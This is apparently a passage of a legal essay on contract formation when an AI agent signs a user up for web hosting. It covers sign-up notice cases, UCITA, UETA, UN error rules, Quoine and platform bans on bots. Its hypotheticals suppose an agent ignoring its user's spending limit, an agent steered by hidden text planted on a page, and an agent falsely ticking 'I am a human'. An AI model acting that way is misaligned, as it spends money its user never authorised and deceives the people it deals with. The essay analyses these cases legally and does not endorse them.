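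Judge Nelson, who wrote that opinion, also wrote separately to criticise the rule it applied. He thought his court had come close to demanding "magic words", whereas traditional contract law lets a court infer assent from what people do. He preferred the Second Circuit's approach, which had enforced a notice that simply began "I agree".

### Grok's sign-up page

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, lost two cases in 2026 over the same kind of page. Austin Skaggs sued over the alleged disclosure of his chats to third parties, and xAI tried to move the case to Texas under its terms. As PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* describes it, the sign-up page was black, with four buttons for signing up in different ways. Below them came a line for people who already had an account, then empty space, and at the very bottom a grey sentence with links in white.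 The judge reasoned that a new user would reach "Already have an account?", see that it didn't apply to them and stop reading.

xAI also relied on the page where Skaggs typed his questions, which stated that he agreed to the terms by messaging Grok. That notice failed as well. The box for questions was in the top third of the page, the notice was at the bottom, and the links weren't underlined.

The judge did accept that Skaggs should have expected some terms, since he had opened an optional account and used it repeatedly for sensitive questions. This wasn't enough to save a notice that he would probably not have seen. The lawyer Rob Freund, whom PPC Land quotes, points out that a mandatory checkbox would have avoided the whole argument. Goldman, in *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*, likewise thinks that xAI could easily have fixed the page. (TOS stands for terms of service.)

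Devin Rose opened a free Grok account with the "Sign up with email" button and later paid $30 for a month of the premium version. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026), he alleges that it renewed for three more months because he couldn't work out how to cancel. On October 22 a second judge refused to send his case to arbitration, for much the same reasons as in *Skaggs*. Goldman (2026), in *Catching Up on X’s TOS Formation Cases*, notes that the notice referred to "continuing" but the buttons were labelled "Sign up with", another possible flaw, which the judge didn't expressly address.

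Between those two rulings, the Ninth Circuit applied the test to a home-security company's checkout page in *Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Inc.* (2026). A warning that the site would save the customer's card details was larger and darker than the notice of terms just below it. The judges treated this as evidence that the company knew how to get a customer's attention and hadn't done so for its terms. A later form said the customer agreed "by submitting this number", but its button was labelled "Next".

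### How much depends on small differences

Courts reach very different results on similar pages. Judge Bybee warned in his dissent in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* that minor differences between websites would produce opposite results, and Goldman, in *The Ninth Circuit’s Flood of TOS Formation Cases*, thinks later rulings support the warning. In *Blackburn v. ClassPass*, for example, a trial judge held a different ClassPass customer to the company's terms based on sign-ups in 2019 and 2023.

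Where a case is heard also matters. In October 2026, a New York court enforced the terms of X, xAI's sister company, against a user who had signed up beside a blue, underlined link and later clicked "Got It" on a pop-up about new terms. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland and Virginia, also enforced a sign-in wrap in *Dhruva v. CuriosityStream* (2025). The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Circuit Courts Provide Contrasting Perspectives on the Enforceability of Sign-In Wrap Agreements* contrasts that decision with the two Ninth Circuit rulings from the same year.

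Even a fairly clear notice can fail if the customer has no reason to expect terms. In *Cody v. Jill Acquisition* (2025), a woman bought clothes online without opening an account. *Visual comparison in online contract formation* (Tushnet, 2025) describes a notice stating that clicking "Place Order" meant agreeing to the terms, with a blue, underlined link to them. The court still refused to enforce the terms. According to Proskauer, the main reason was that guest customers are less likely to expect a continuing relationship with the shop.

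Courts have had little difficulty extending the test from websites to kiosks. In *Beckett v. Bitcoin Depot, Inc*, decided in the Southern District of Indiana in February 2026, a 66-year-old man had put $7,000 into a Bitcoin ATM on the instructions of a scammer posing as Microsoft support. He accepted the operator's terms on the machine's screen before each of three deposits, and the court sent his claims to arbitration. He didn't dispute that he had agreed, so the ruling is weak authority on what a screen must show. The District Court for the District of Columbia also sent a kiosk case to arbitration in *Gaynor v. Bitcoin Depot, Inc* (2026). The law firm Proskauer saw no reason to expect courts to treat kiosks differently from websites. That seems right, because a person still looks at a kiosk's screen, whereas there may be no person looking when an AI agent accepts terms.

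### Why the test fits machines badly

In *Godun*, the Ninth Circuit said that deciding whether a notice is conspicuous is "necessarily a visual and aesthetic analysis". How much of that analysis applies to an AI agent depends on how the agent reads the page. Some agents work from the page's underlying code, where a faint grey sentence is as legible as a bold headline. Others work from screenshots, which is closer to what people do, but they may pick up small print that most people would miss, or miss something that most people would see. An agent may also sign up through an interface built for software, which has no page to look at and may not present any terms.

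Assumptions about how people read don't carry over well to programs either. The judge in *Skaggs* thought that a new user would stop reading at a line meant for existing users, but a program that loads the page's code receives every line. The difference can also hurt the platform, because people will immediately see a notice in a large banner stored as an image, but a program that processes only text may miss it.

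For assent to be unambiguous, the Ninth Circuit wants the notice's wording to match the button, so that customers know the legal effect of clicking it. This requirement looks easier to apply to software because it is mostly about words. A language model can probably tell that "by signing up" doesn't match a button labelled "Continue". But even if the model can work out the legal effect of clicking, that is very little evidence of what Maya knew.

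The context of the transaction carries over best to AI agents, because a court can ask what the user expected and doesn't have to treat the software as having expectations. Courts consider whether the customer should have expected a continuing relationship with terms attached, and Maya plainly wanted one, since her website needs hosting every day.

### Three possible tests

None of these rulings involved an AI agent, so a court hearing Maya's case will have to choose what to measure from at least three candidates.

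A court could apply a **screen test**, asking what a reasonable person would have seen on the page, even though no person was looking at it. This keeps the existing case law and fits the platform's position, since the platform designs one page and often can't tell who or what is using it. It also gives platforms a reason to keep their pages clear. In *Skaggs*, the judge stressed that xAI had taken a risk by choosing a faint notice over a tick box. That reasoning applies equally when a customer uses an agent.

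One objection is that the test is a fiction, since a court might excuse Maya from terms because of their font size even though the font size made no difference to what happened. The court wouldn't need the fiction if the agent had shown her the terms before signing up, because she would have had actual notice. A more serious problem is that the test gives no answer when the platform offers only an interface for software.

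Under a **processing test**, a court could instead ask which terms the agent actually processed. This test doesn't require a screen, and a good log could prove what the agent processed. But the court would have to impute the agent's knowledge to Maya, which is doubtful if the agent is only a tool.

It would also create bad incentives. A platform could put its terms in page code that people never see, and a developer could attract customers with an agent that never opens terms. Two people who used the same website on the same day could have different contracts because one agent worked from code and the other from screenshots, and the platform would have no way to know which contract it had made with each person.

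**The delegation test.** The third possibility is to look at what the principal knew, or had reason to know, when she handed over the task. This test has the advantage of examining a person's knowledge, and it fits California's rule on assent by conduct, which also depends on what a person had reason to know.

Because almost everybody knows that websites have terms, a delegation test alone would give Maya less protection than she would have had if she had signed up herself. Skaggs had every reason to expect terms, and Rose didn't dispute that his sign-up pointed to a continuing relationship, yet both won because the notice itself was too hard to see. The test seems more useful for deciding whether Maya assented at all than which terms she assented to.

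### Maya's sign-up under each test

Suppose the platform's page has an empty box beside "I agree to the Terms of Service", in ordinary type with a blue link, and the agent ticks it. Then suppose instead that the page looks like Grok's, and the agent presses "Sign up with email" above a faint grey notice. In both cases, assume the agent's act counts as Maya's.

| Test | Clear box, ticked by the agent | Faint link at the bottom of the page |
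|---|---|---|
| Screen: what would a person have seen? | Terms probably included | Terms probably excluded in California, less certain elsewhere |
| Processing: what did the software take in? | Included if the words beside the box are enough, uncertain if the agent had to open the terms | Probably included if the agent worked from the page's code, perhaps not if it worked from a screenshot |
| Delegation: what did Maya know? | Probably included if she expected the agent to accept terms | Possibly included, although a human customer might escape them |

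The tests mostly agree about the ticked box. Maya's best argument is that she never touched it, so for her it was no different from the pre-ticked boxes in *Godun*. The comparison is weak because JustAnswer's own website had ticked those boxes, so the ticks proved nothing about the customers. Maya's box was empty until software she had sent to the site ticked it.

Even here, the processing test raises the question of whether Maya is bound if her agent ticked the box without opening the link, since it then took in only the fact that terms existed. Knowing that much is enough to bind a human customer, and it isn't clear why Maya should be treated more favorably.

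With the faint link, the outcome depends on which test applies. Under the screen test, Maya could probably sue in court, and the platform would lose its indemnity. She would still have hosting at the price on the checkout page. Under the processing test, she could lose the right to sue and have to indemnify the platform because her agent was good at finding small print. That would be odd, because the notice would be just as badly designed and Maya would know no more about it.

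The screen test seems the best minimum where there is a page that people can use. It requires no new law, and Maya doesn't lose the protection of a clear-notice rule simply by delegating. A court could still hold her to terms that were only faintly disclosed if she actually knew about them, for instance from using the same host before.

### Programs that keep coming back

The closest thing to a precedent for software that encounters terms is a line of cases in which companies used programs to collect data from other companies' websites. In these cases, courts have mostly relied on what the company behind the program knew.

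In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio sold web hosting and wanted to reach people who had just registered a domain name. Its program queried Register.com's database every day for their contact details. Each response included a notice restricting the use of the data for mass marketing. Verio argued that it had never agreed to this restriction, because the notice came only after it had the data.

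The Second Circuit rejected this argument and compared Verio to someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand and sees the price sign only after biting into it. That person may owe nothing the first time, but can't claim to be surprised by the sign if they come back every day for another apple. Verio admitted that it knew the terms, so the court held it to them even though nobody had clicked "I agree".

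In *Cairo v. Crossmedia Services* (2005), Cairo's programs copied advertisements for store sales from Crossmedia's pages, and Cairo argued that the programs couldn't read the terms. A California judge held that repeated automated use could itself be grounds for treating Cairo as knowing the terms, even before Crossmedia complained. In *Internet Archive v. Shell* (2007), a website owner claimed that a library's archiving program had accepted her terms by copying her pages. A Colorado judge allowed the contract claim to continue, but the parties settled before the court decided whether the program's visits had made a contract.

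Maya's sign-up looks like the first apple in *Register.com*, because she hadn't dealt with the platform before and didn't know its terms. Regular use of the agent would weaken her position. Suppose the agent checks the platform's prices for her every morning, and the platform e-mails her a copy of its terms. If she reads the e-mail and lets the agent carry on, *Register.com* is a good precedent for binding her, even if the link to the terms on the website is hard to see.

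*Cairo* is a more dangerous precedent for ordinary users. A company that builds a program to copy a particular website can reasonably be expected to look at that website's terms. But Maya may not know which sites her agent visits, so it would be hard to justify treating her as knowing all their terms just because the visits were automated and frequent.

Repeated use also matters when terms change. PPC Land reports that Amazon restored an arbitration clause for its customers in August 2026 without asking them to acknowledge it, and that Amazon treats continued use as acceptance. An agent that reorders household supplies every month would continue to use the service even if the customer never visited the site.

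This technique has limits. Goldman describes *Trimble v. Entrata*, a Fourth Circuit decision from the same month, in which tenants had to tick a box before paying rent through an online portal. The portal's terms also bound every visitor to whatever version was online that day. The majority held that the arbitration clause was worthless as a promise under Maryland law, because the company could change it at will and tenants had to visit the site to see a change, which meant accepting it. The same reasoning would help a principal whose agent visits every day and "accepts" each new version before any person could see it.

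### UCITA and the "reasonably configured" agent

One American statute, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act of 1999 (UCITA), deals directly with an electronic agent's assent to terms. It covers software licences and contracts for access to online systems, so it would probably cover Maya's hosting but not a pair of running shoes. It is in force only in Virginia and Maryland, which both enacted it in 2000.

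UCITA has separate rules for people and programs. A person has an opportunity to review terms only if the other side presents them in a way that ought to get a reasonable person's attention. An electronic agent has that opportunity only if the terms are available in a form that a "reasonably configured" electronic agent could react to. If the agent has had this opportunity and then does something that indicates acceptance, it has assented. Another section makes people responsible for the operations of an electronic agent they selected, even if no individual knew what it was doing.

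This is an objective version of the processing test. The court asks what a reasonably configured agent could have done, so it doesn't need a log of what Maya's agent actually did. The platform can design for that standard instead of guessing which agents will visit. Maya also couldn't escape the terms by choosing an agent that ignores them.

In 1999, few programs could process a paragraph of legal English, so the rule probably gave users some protection against terms written only for people. Language models can process almost any text, including faint grey print at the bottom of a page. A platform could argue that every notice in legible English now satisfies the rule. On that reading, the rule protects users less as their agents improve.

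Maya's best reply would rely on the word "react". An agent may be able to process an arbitration clause but have no instructions about whether to accept one. If a reasonably configured agent is one that can refuse terms or bring them back to its user, a sign-up process that leaves no time for either might fail the test. But the platform could plausibly reply that an agent can always react by leaving the page.

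UCITA's failure to spread had little to do with this rule. The act began as a planned addition to the UCC, but the American Law Institute withdrew from the project in 1999 and the commissioners went ahead alone. Consumer groups, libraries, large software customers and many state attorneys general opposed it. They objected that it let sellers reveal terms after the customer had paid, and that it favoured software companies in disputes over how customers could use the software. The first version also let sellers disable a customer's software remotely in some circumstances. Braucher, one of the act's critics, later represented a coalition of digital-product customers without pay.

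Iowa, North Carolina, West Virginia and Vermont passed laws to protect their residents from contracts that chose UCITA as the governing law. The American Bar Association declined to endorse the act, and the commissioners stopped promoting it in 2003. A platform that asks a court in another state to adopt the act's rule on electronic agents will have to explain why so few legislatures passed the act, though this history doesn't show that the rule itself was bad.

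The rule is most useful where the screen test gives no answer. If the platform sends its terms only to software, a court can't ask what a person would have seen, but it can ask whether a reasonably configured agent could have dealt with them. On its own, the rule would bind Maya to terms that no person could have read. Uganda's requirement that a person could have reviewed the terms would prevent that. With both requirements, a court could hold Maya to terms sent through a software interface only if her agent could act on them and she could have read them somewhere in ordinary English.

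## What if the agent made a mistake, overspent or was deceived?

Suppose now that Maya's agent signs her up for a 12-month plan at $95 a month. Her limit of $40 a month would have come to $480 for the year, and the platform wants $1,140. Suppose too that a court treats the agent's click as her act, so she can escape only if the law lets her undo the contract. How the agent came to overspend may matter:

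- It misread her prompt. It took the $40 as a limit for basic hosting and added backups and e-mail for another $55 a month.
- It ignored the limit. Its log repeats the $40 correctly, but it bought the $95 plan anyway.
- Somebody deceived it. A page it visited contained text that people couldn't see, and that text steered it towards the more expensive plan.

Proskauer gives similar examples of misreading and overspending. A user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and gets 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. Another asks for running shoes under $100 and gets a pair from Britain for £250.

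### Does UETA let Maya cancel?

Section 10 of UETA probably doesn't protect people like Maya from mistakes by their own agents. It lets individuals avoid transactions over mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's software, if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. Some readers think it goes further. The Future of Privacy Forum, for example, writes that this right extends to a shopping agent's transactions and that companies can't use contract terms to get around it.

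The section applies when a change or error occurs in an electronic record during a transmission between the parties. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws illustrated both with an order for 100 widgets. It is a change if the buyer's own computer system turns the order into one for 1,000, and an error if the buyer types 1,000 by accident. Maya's case fits neither example well. Her agent composed an order for a $95 plan, and the platform received exactly that order. Maya had not sent an order for a $40 plan that a system then altered.

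If a court applied section 10 anyway, it would start with any security procedure the parties had agreed to use to detect changes or errors. If only one party followed the procedure, and the other would have caught the problem by following it too, the party that complied may avoid the effect of the faulty record. This rule covers machine errors as well as human ones, so it could help Maya. For example, if she and the platform had agreed that it would call her to confirm any order above $500, and it skipped a call that would have caught the mistake, she could get out of the contract.

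But the agreement has to be between Maya and the platform. A spending cap she set up with a payment company isn't enough unless the platform also agreed to check it. A new customer has rarely agreed on anything with a platform before signing up, so the rule is more useful between regular trading partners, who can write such a check into their main contract.

The right that the Future of Privacy Forum has in mind, which comes next, lets an individual avoid the effect of a record that resulted from their own error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", if that agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The typical case is a shopper who types 12 instead of 1 on a website that processes the order immediately. The drafters reasoned that two humans would be more likely to correct the slip before anyone acted on it, whereas a machine may already have shipped the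 goods.

Maya made no such slip herself; her agent overspent while dealing with the platform's software in her place. According to the drafters' comments, this right covers only human error. A "system error" by an electronic agent falls under the rule on agreed procedures or, if that doesn't apply, the general law of mistake. So a buyer whose own system changes an order from 100 widgets to 1,000 has no automatic right to cancel.

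Maya's best reply is that if the agent's click counts as hers, its error arguably should too, because the drafters treated a person's acts as including those of the person's electronic agents. The argument has some appeal, but this right belongs to individuals, and UETA uses "individual" for human beings and "person" for a wider class that includes companies. Even if the argument succeeded, it might not help her much. A website can defeat the right by showing a confirmation screen before the order goes through, as many checkout pages do. If the agent's error counts as Maya's, its chance to check that screen should count as hers as well.

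She might argue instead that the agent belongs to the developer, so she was dealing with another person's electronic agent when she wrote her prompt. That argument could cover a mistyped prompt, such as $400 for $40, but not an agent that disregards a correct one. It also fits poorly with the rest of the rule, because the "other person" she must notify is the platform, which received the order and supplied the service. If the agent isn't hers, she has a better defence, since section 14 covers only contracts made by the parties' own electronic agents.

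The Future of Privacy Forum's reading is much stronger when the seller supplies the AI agent. Suppose Maya asks a hosting company's chatbot for hosting, types 10 years instead of 1, and gets a 10-year plan with no chance to check it. She has made an error in dealing with another person's electronic agent, so section 10 applies.

Even then, once she learns of the error, she must promptly tell the seller about it and make clear that she didn't intend to be bound. She must also take reasonable steps to return what she received, or to destroy it if the seller prefers, and she must not have benefited from it. These conditions are easier to meet with unworn shoes, which can be sent back, than with a week of web hosting, which can't. The drafters regarded access to information alone as a benefit, so a seller might even argue that having an open account is enough to defeat her right.

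The seller's terms can't remove this right, because section 10 bars the parties from varying it. The parties also can't vary the provision that leaves all other errors to the law of mistake and their contract. But that provision gives Maya limited help because it gives effect to the contract, so the platform's terms may still put the risk of an agent's errors on the customer. Ordinary contract law decides whether they do so validly. Proskauer thinks section 10 may be relevant to misunderstood prompts, but it also looks to the contract and the law of mistake to resolve them.

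### The UN rules on errors

Article 14 of the UN Convention closely resembles UETA's rule for individuals. A natural person who makes an input error in a message to another party's automated system and gets no chance to correct it may withdraw the part of the message containing the error. Someone who typed the wrong quantity could withdraw just that number, although the order might then be too vague to form a contract.

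In its explanatory note, UNCITRAL limits article 14 to errors by humans, "as opposed to a computer or other machine". The right to withdraw an error belongs to whoever the human was acting for. So Maya's pottery business can withdraw a mistake made by an employee who mistypes an order, but not one made by its AI agent. UNCITRAL considered whether people should always be responsible for messages that their systems generated in ways they couldn't reasonably have anticipated. It thought the answer might depend on factors such as how much control the user had over the software, and left the problem to national courts.

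UNCITRAL returned to the problem in its 2024 Model Law. Under the optional article 8, the platform can't rely on what Maya's agent did if she "could not reasonably have expected" it and the platform knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. UNCITRAL's guide (2025) applies this to systems that work as designed but produce an unexpected output, as well as to programming errors and interference by third parties. This reading is broad enough to cover a misread prompt, an ignored limit and hidden text.

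A court would judge objectively what Maya could have expected, looking at the type of contract, trade customs and perhaps what the developer had told her about the software. A warning that the agent may exceed its budget would count against her, although UNCITRAL accepts that users may not readily understand such information. Since she gave a clear limit, she has a fair argument that she couldn't have expected a $1,140 bill.

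The condition about the platform's knowledge is a bigger obstacle for Maya. The platform received an order for a plan that it sells every day at its published price, and nothing showed that she had a limit. She could meet the condition if her agent had told the platform about the limit, or if the platform itself had planted the hidden text. The dog-food order might also meet it, since few households need 101 two-packs.

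| Rule | Whose mistake it covers | Main conditions | Can the parties agree otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UETA, section 10(2) | An individual's, in dealing with the other side's software | No chance to correct it, prompt notice, return of what the individual received, no benefit | No |
| UN Convention, article 14 | A human's input error | No chance to correct it, early notice, no material benefit | Yes |
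| Model Law, article 8 | An unexpected act by the software | The user couldn't have expected it, and the other side knew or should have known that the user didn't | Yes |

### *Quoine* and the law of mistake

None of these rules gives Maya a clear way out of the contract, so she would have to rely on the general law of mistake. A court could take guidance from *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal case in which both sides had traded through programs.

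Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing buy and sell orders on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed those orders. The program could no longer get outside prices and stopped working, and the number of standing orders fell over the next six days. Two customers had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency. The exchange's software then calculated that they might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

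That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written a program that offered ether at 10 bitcoin each whenever it had too little market data to work out a price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described a filled order as irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

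Quoine argued that the trades were void because its customers had been mistaken about the price. In Singapore, a contract is void at common law if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. Under the more flexible rules of equity, a court can also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably.

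No human on either side knew about the trades as they happened, so four of the five judges looked at what B2C2's programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the contracts formed. The programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the judges could trace what B2C2's program did back to his decisions. They asked whether he had known that only someone making a mistake would accept his price and had set out to exploit that, and they found that he hadn't. He chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he learned of the exchange's problems only after the trades.

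The majority also held that the customers hadn't been mistaken about a term. The exchange's software had bought at the best available price, as designed, and the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract but lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for it.

Jonathan Mance, who dissented, thought it artificial to judge the trades by what a programmer had foreseen long before. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning what had happened. Boonen himself reacted the next morning by e-mailing Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let the trades be undone, because the error was obvious and nobody suggested that reversing it would harm B2C2 or anyone else.

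### Would the law of mistake help Maya?

The platform could rely on *Quoine* fairly easily, because ordinary sign-up software is deterministic and the people who programmed it to sell a $95 plan had no idea that Maya wanted to pay less. Mance's approach wouldn't help her either, because an employee who looked at her order the next morning would see nothing odd about it, but it might help the owner of the 101 two-packs.

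*Quoine* is harder to apply to Maya's own state of mind, because nobody programmed her agent to choose the $95 plan and the developer's engineers had never heard of her budget. The trial judge expected the law to develop for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on Singapore's law of mistake, concentrates on non-deterministic systems that run with no human in the loop. The trial judge also discussed a kitchen blender, where the intention that matters is that of the person who put in the ingredients. Maya prompted the agent, which makes her more like that person than like a programmer, so a court would probably look at what she believed.

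Maya believed that she would pay at most $40 a month. The platform could reply that, like the customers in *Quoine*, she had merely assumed that software would work. But the Singapore Court of Appeal treated the parties in that case as content with whatever the programs did "within the ambit of their programmed parameters", and an agent that ignores a $40 limit has arguably gone outside its parameters. Maya therefore has a good argument that she made a relevant mistake, but she would still have to show that the platform knew or should have known about it.

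American courts have slightly more room to excuse a mistake. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a party can avoid a contract because of its own mistake about a basic assumption if the mistake has a material effect on the bargain and the party didn't bear the risk of it. The other side must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcement must be unconscionable. Maya could argue unconscionability without proving what the platform knew. But a court is unlikely to find it unconscionable to hold her to a year of hosting at the normal price, even at $660 over her budget. A small business whose agent had committed it to 10 years of corporate hosting would have a better case. The platform would also argue that Maya bore the risk, since she knowingly let software buy a plan she hadn't seen.

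Under these rules, it makes little difference whether the agent misread Maya's instructions or ignored them, because the platform received the same order either way. It could matter if a court applied agency law by analogy, since an agent that reasonably misreads its instructions may still be acting within its authority.

Hidden text is different from an ordinary mistake because someone has behaved wrongly, and Maya's position depends on who planted it. If the platform did, it caused the mistake, and a court should readily release her from the contract, perhaps for fraud as well. If a stranger planted the text on a review site, the platform is innocent. The majority in *Quoine* considered a similar situation. If B tells A something false and A therefore accepts an offer from C, who knew nothing about it, A's contract with C stands.

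The American Restatement protects A a little more, allowing A to avoid the contract until C, acting in good faith, has given value or materially relied on it. A host that opens accounts within minutes would soon have done so. Maya would have a stronger case if the reviewer was earning commission from the platform, because she could then argue that the platform should be held responsible for the reviewer's conduct.

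Consumers in the EU and the UK usually have a simpler remedy. They can withdraw from most online purchases of services within 14 days without giving a reason, although they may have to pay for any service they asked to start in the meantime. Maya wouldn't need to prove that anyone had made a mistake.

### How developers' terms move the loss to users

If Maya can't undo the contract, she will want the developer to pay, but developers use their terms to prevent this. The social network X changed its terms on October 9, 2026, and treats anyone who continued to use it from that date as having agreed. According to X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), users are responsible for their use of the service, including "features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms have much the same effect.

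Proskauer found that the terms for early AI-agent devices generally went further and required users to indemnify the company against claims arising from the devices' use. Under such a clause, Maya might have to pay the platform's bill and also cover the developer's costs if the platform sued the developer. Wording as broad as X's also does not distinguish between an agent that misreads its user, one that ignores a limit and one deceived by a stranger.

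These clauses matter most when one company both supplies the agent and sells the service, because they are then part of the contract between buyer and seller. If a hosting company's own agent signed Maya up for the $95 plan, the company could cite such a clause against her directly. But if she had mistyped her request and the agent gave her no chance to correct it, section 10 of UETA would override the clause, provided she met that section's other conditions.

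Terms can also fail to protect the company that wrote them. A risk statement on Quoine's website reserved a right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court found that nothing in Quoine's contract with B2C2 allowed it to cancel.

### What recourse remains against the developer?

A developer's disclaimer may not hold if the company hid it or consumer law prohibits it. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that clauses placing all responsibility on users could be challenged as unconscionable. It adds that a developer may break consumer-protection or antitrust law if it favours its own products or makes sellers pay to appear in its agent's results. Maya would therefore want to know whether the platform had paid to appear.

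Her claim would probably be strongest if the agent ignored a limit that the developer advertised as firm. She could then complain of a broken promise or a misleading advertisement, and a general warning that AI makes mistakes would be a weak defense. Her claim would be weaker if the agent misread her prompt, because "hosting for at most $40" leaves some doubt about whether backups and e-mail count. If hidden text deceived the agent, she would probably have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions, which could require expensive expert evidence.

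Even a good claim may be worth little. Maya was willing to pay $480 for hosting, so her loss is at most $660, and less if she uses the backups. Few people would hire a lawyer over that amount. Users with the same complaint could share the cost in a class action, but X's terms, for example, ban class actions where the law allows such a ban. They also send disputes with most users outside Europe to courts in Texas.

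Competition might eventually produce better terms. Proskauer points out that in 2023 the major providers of generative AI began to indemnify their users against intellectual-property claims over the output, with some exceptions. A developer could similarly promise to refund any purchase that exceeds a limit the user has clearly set.

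## Can a platform refuse AI agents, and is there a contract if it does?

Maya's agent accepted terms that forbid automated sign-ups. A court could conclude that there is no contract, because the platform never offered one to software. The court could instead find that there is a contract and that Maya broke it by signing up through an agent. Or it could decide that the platform waived the ban by accepting her payment.

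A ban matters only if it covers the agent, and older wording may not. Amazon's Conditions of Use, as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*, prohibit "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools" and the use of "account information for the benefit of any third party". Engadget thought a shopping agent could violate both clauses, depending on the definitions. But an agent that buys socks gathers data only to complete the purchase, and it uses the account for the account holder's benefit. Courts often read unclear standard terms against the business that wrote them, so a platform that wants to keep AI agents out should name them. The ban on Maya's platform is clearer than Amazon's because it refers to automated sign-ups.

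### Was the offer open to software?

A business can generally choose whom it deals with. In *Boulton v Jones*, an English case from 1857, Jones ordered leather hose from a shopkeeper who owed him money. The shopkeeper had just sold the business to his foreman, Boulton, who filled the order and sent a bill. Jones didn't have to pay, because he had made his offer to the shopkeeper. Maya could argue that the platform likewise made its offer only to people who sign up themselves.

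A ban on automated sign-ups could limit the platform's offer without ever becoming a term of Maya's contract, so this argument isn't circular. Similarly, an offer to the first 100 customers excludes the 101st, whether or not that customer agreed to the limit.

The comparison with Boulton is weak, however, because he was a different person from the shopkeeper. If the software is only a tool, the person accepting the offer is Maya, and the platform objected only to how she signed up. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts distinguishes between an offer that prescribes a manner of acceptance, which the customer must follow, and one that merely suggests it. Cloudflare's rule that a human must accept its terms looks like a prescription, but a ban halfway down the linked terms, in a list of things customers mustn't do, looks more like a promise by the customer.

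The platform also acted as though someone had accepted when its server opened an account, charged a card and issued an access key. A court might treat Maya's order as the offer and the opening of the account as the acceptance. In that case the platform would have accepted through its own software, and a limit on who could accept the platform's offer would be irrelevant.

The platform might also argue that UETA doesn't apply because it agreed to deal electronically with people, not programs. That reading is strained, because UETA's requirement that the parties agree to deal electronically is about the medium. The argument would also achieve very little. UETA's rule that two programs can form a contract wouldn't apply, but ordinary contract law would still govern whether there was an agreement, and E-SIGN would still apply.

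Platforms have little reason to want this outcome. Without a contract, Maya's platform couldn't use its arbitration clause or its indemnity, and it could probably recover only a reasonable price for the hosting she had used. Maya would gain more, since she wouldn't have to pay for the remaining months. A court would probably be reluctant to allow this, because the ban exists to protect the platform and she would be relying on her own agent's disregard of it.

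If a sign-up page asks the customer to confirm "I am a human" and Maya's agent ticks the box, the agent has made a false statement to the platform. A party deceived by a misrepresentation can usually choose to cancel the contract, so the platform could end the deal or keep it, but Maya couldn't use the false statement to get out.

### A contract broken as soon as it is made

If the ban is one of the customer's promises, most of these difficulties disappear. Maya has a contract and owes the price, but she has broken one of the contract's terms.

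Courts have enforced bans on automated use in this way. hiQ Labs, which used software to collect data from LinkedIn profiles, won a Ninth Circuit ruling under the federal anti-hacking law. But the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's User Agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles, as the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) recounts. The case ended in a consent judgment that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. hiQ's whole business depended on the scraping, so the damages are no guide to what Maya might owe for one sign-up.

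By the time Maya had a contract, her agent had finished signing up, and a person can't sensibly promise not to do something that is already over. A court could instead read the clause as a statement that no automation was involved, which was false when the agent ticked the box. Or it could apply the clause to later conduct, for instance if the agent logged in the following week to change the site's settings.

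Damages for the sign-up itself would be close to zero, since a hosting company loses almost nothing when a program fills in a form correctly. Closing the account would hurt Maya more, because her website would go down. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) reports that Amazon's terms allow it to close the accounts of customers who direct AI agents in violation of those terms, but found nothing in the record of Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity to suggest that it had closed any. That restraint is understandable, since Amazon would lose paying customers.

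The platform's terms might allow it to close Maya's account and still collect the rest of the $420. But the platform would save the cost of the hosting it stopped supplying, and a court might treat such a clause as a penalty and refuse to enforce it, at least if the breach did no harm.

### Did taking the money waive the ban?

Waiver means giving up a known right. If the platform charges Maya's card for five months and then closes her account because software opened it, she could argue that the platform had accepted the arrangement.

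Her reply depends on what the platform knew. If the platform couldn't tell her agent from a human customer, it waived nothing by charging the card. If the agent identified itself, or an employee noticed the automated sign-up and allowed it, she has a strong argument for waiver.

The difficult case is when the platform's fraud filter marked the sign-up as probably automated but no employee ever saw the warning. The platform would say that it didn't know an agent was signing up. But if it also argues that Maya knew everything her agent had processed, then a warning generated by its own software should count as its knowledge too.

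Many standard terms provide that a business doesn't waive a right by failing to enforce it. Such a clause helps the platform, but American courts sometimes find that a business has waived the clause itself through a long enough course of conduct.

When the ban is buried in linked terms, Maya's case seems best described as a breach of contract. That description fits the clause's wording and the platform's conduct, and it lets the platform, which the ban protects, decide whether to object. If the platform knows about the agent and keeps charging her, it should no longer be able to object. The argument that no contract exists is much stronger when the sign-up visibly requires a human to accept and an agent gets around that step.

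### Amazon goes to court

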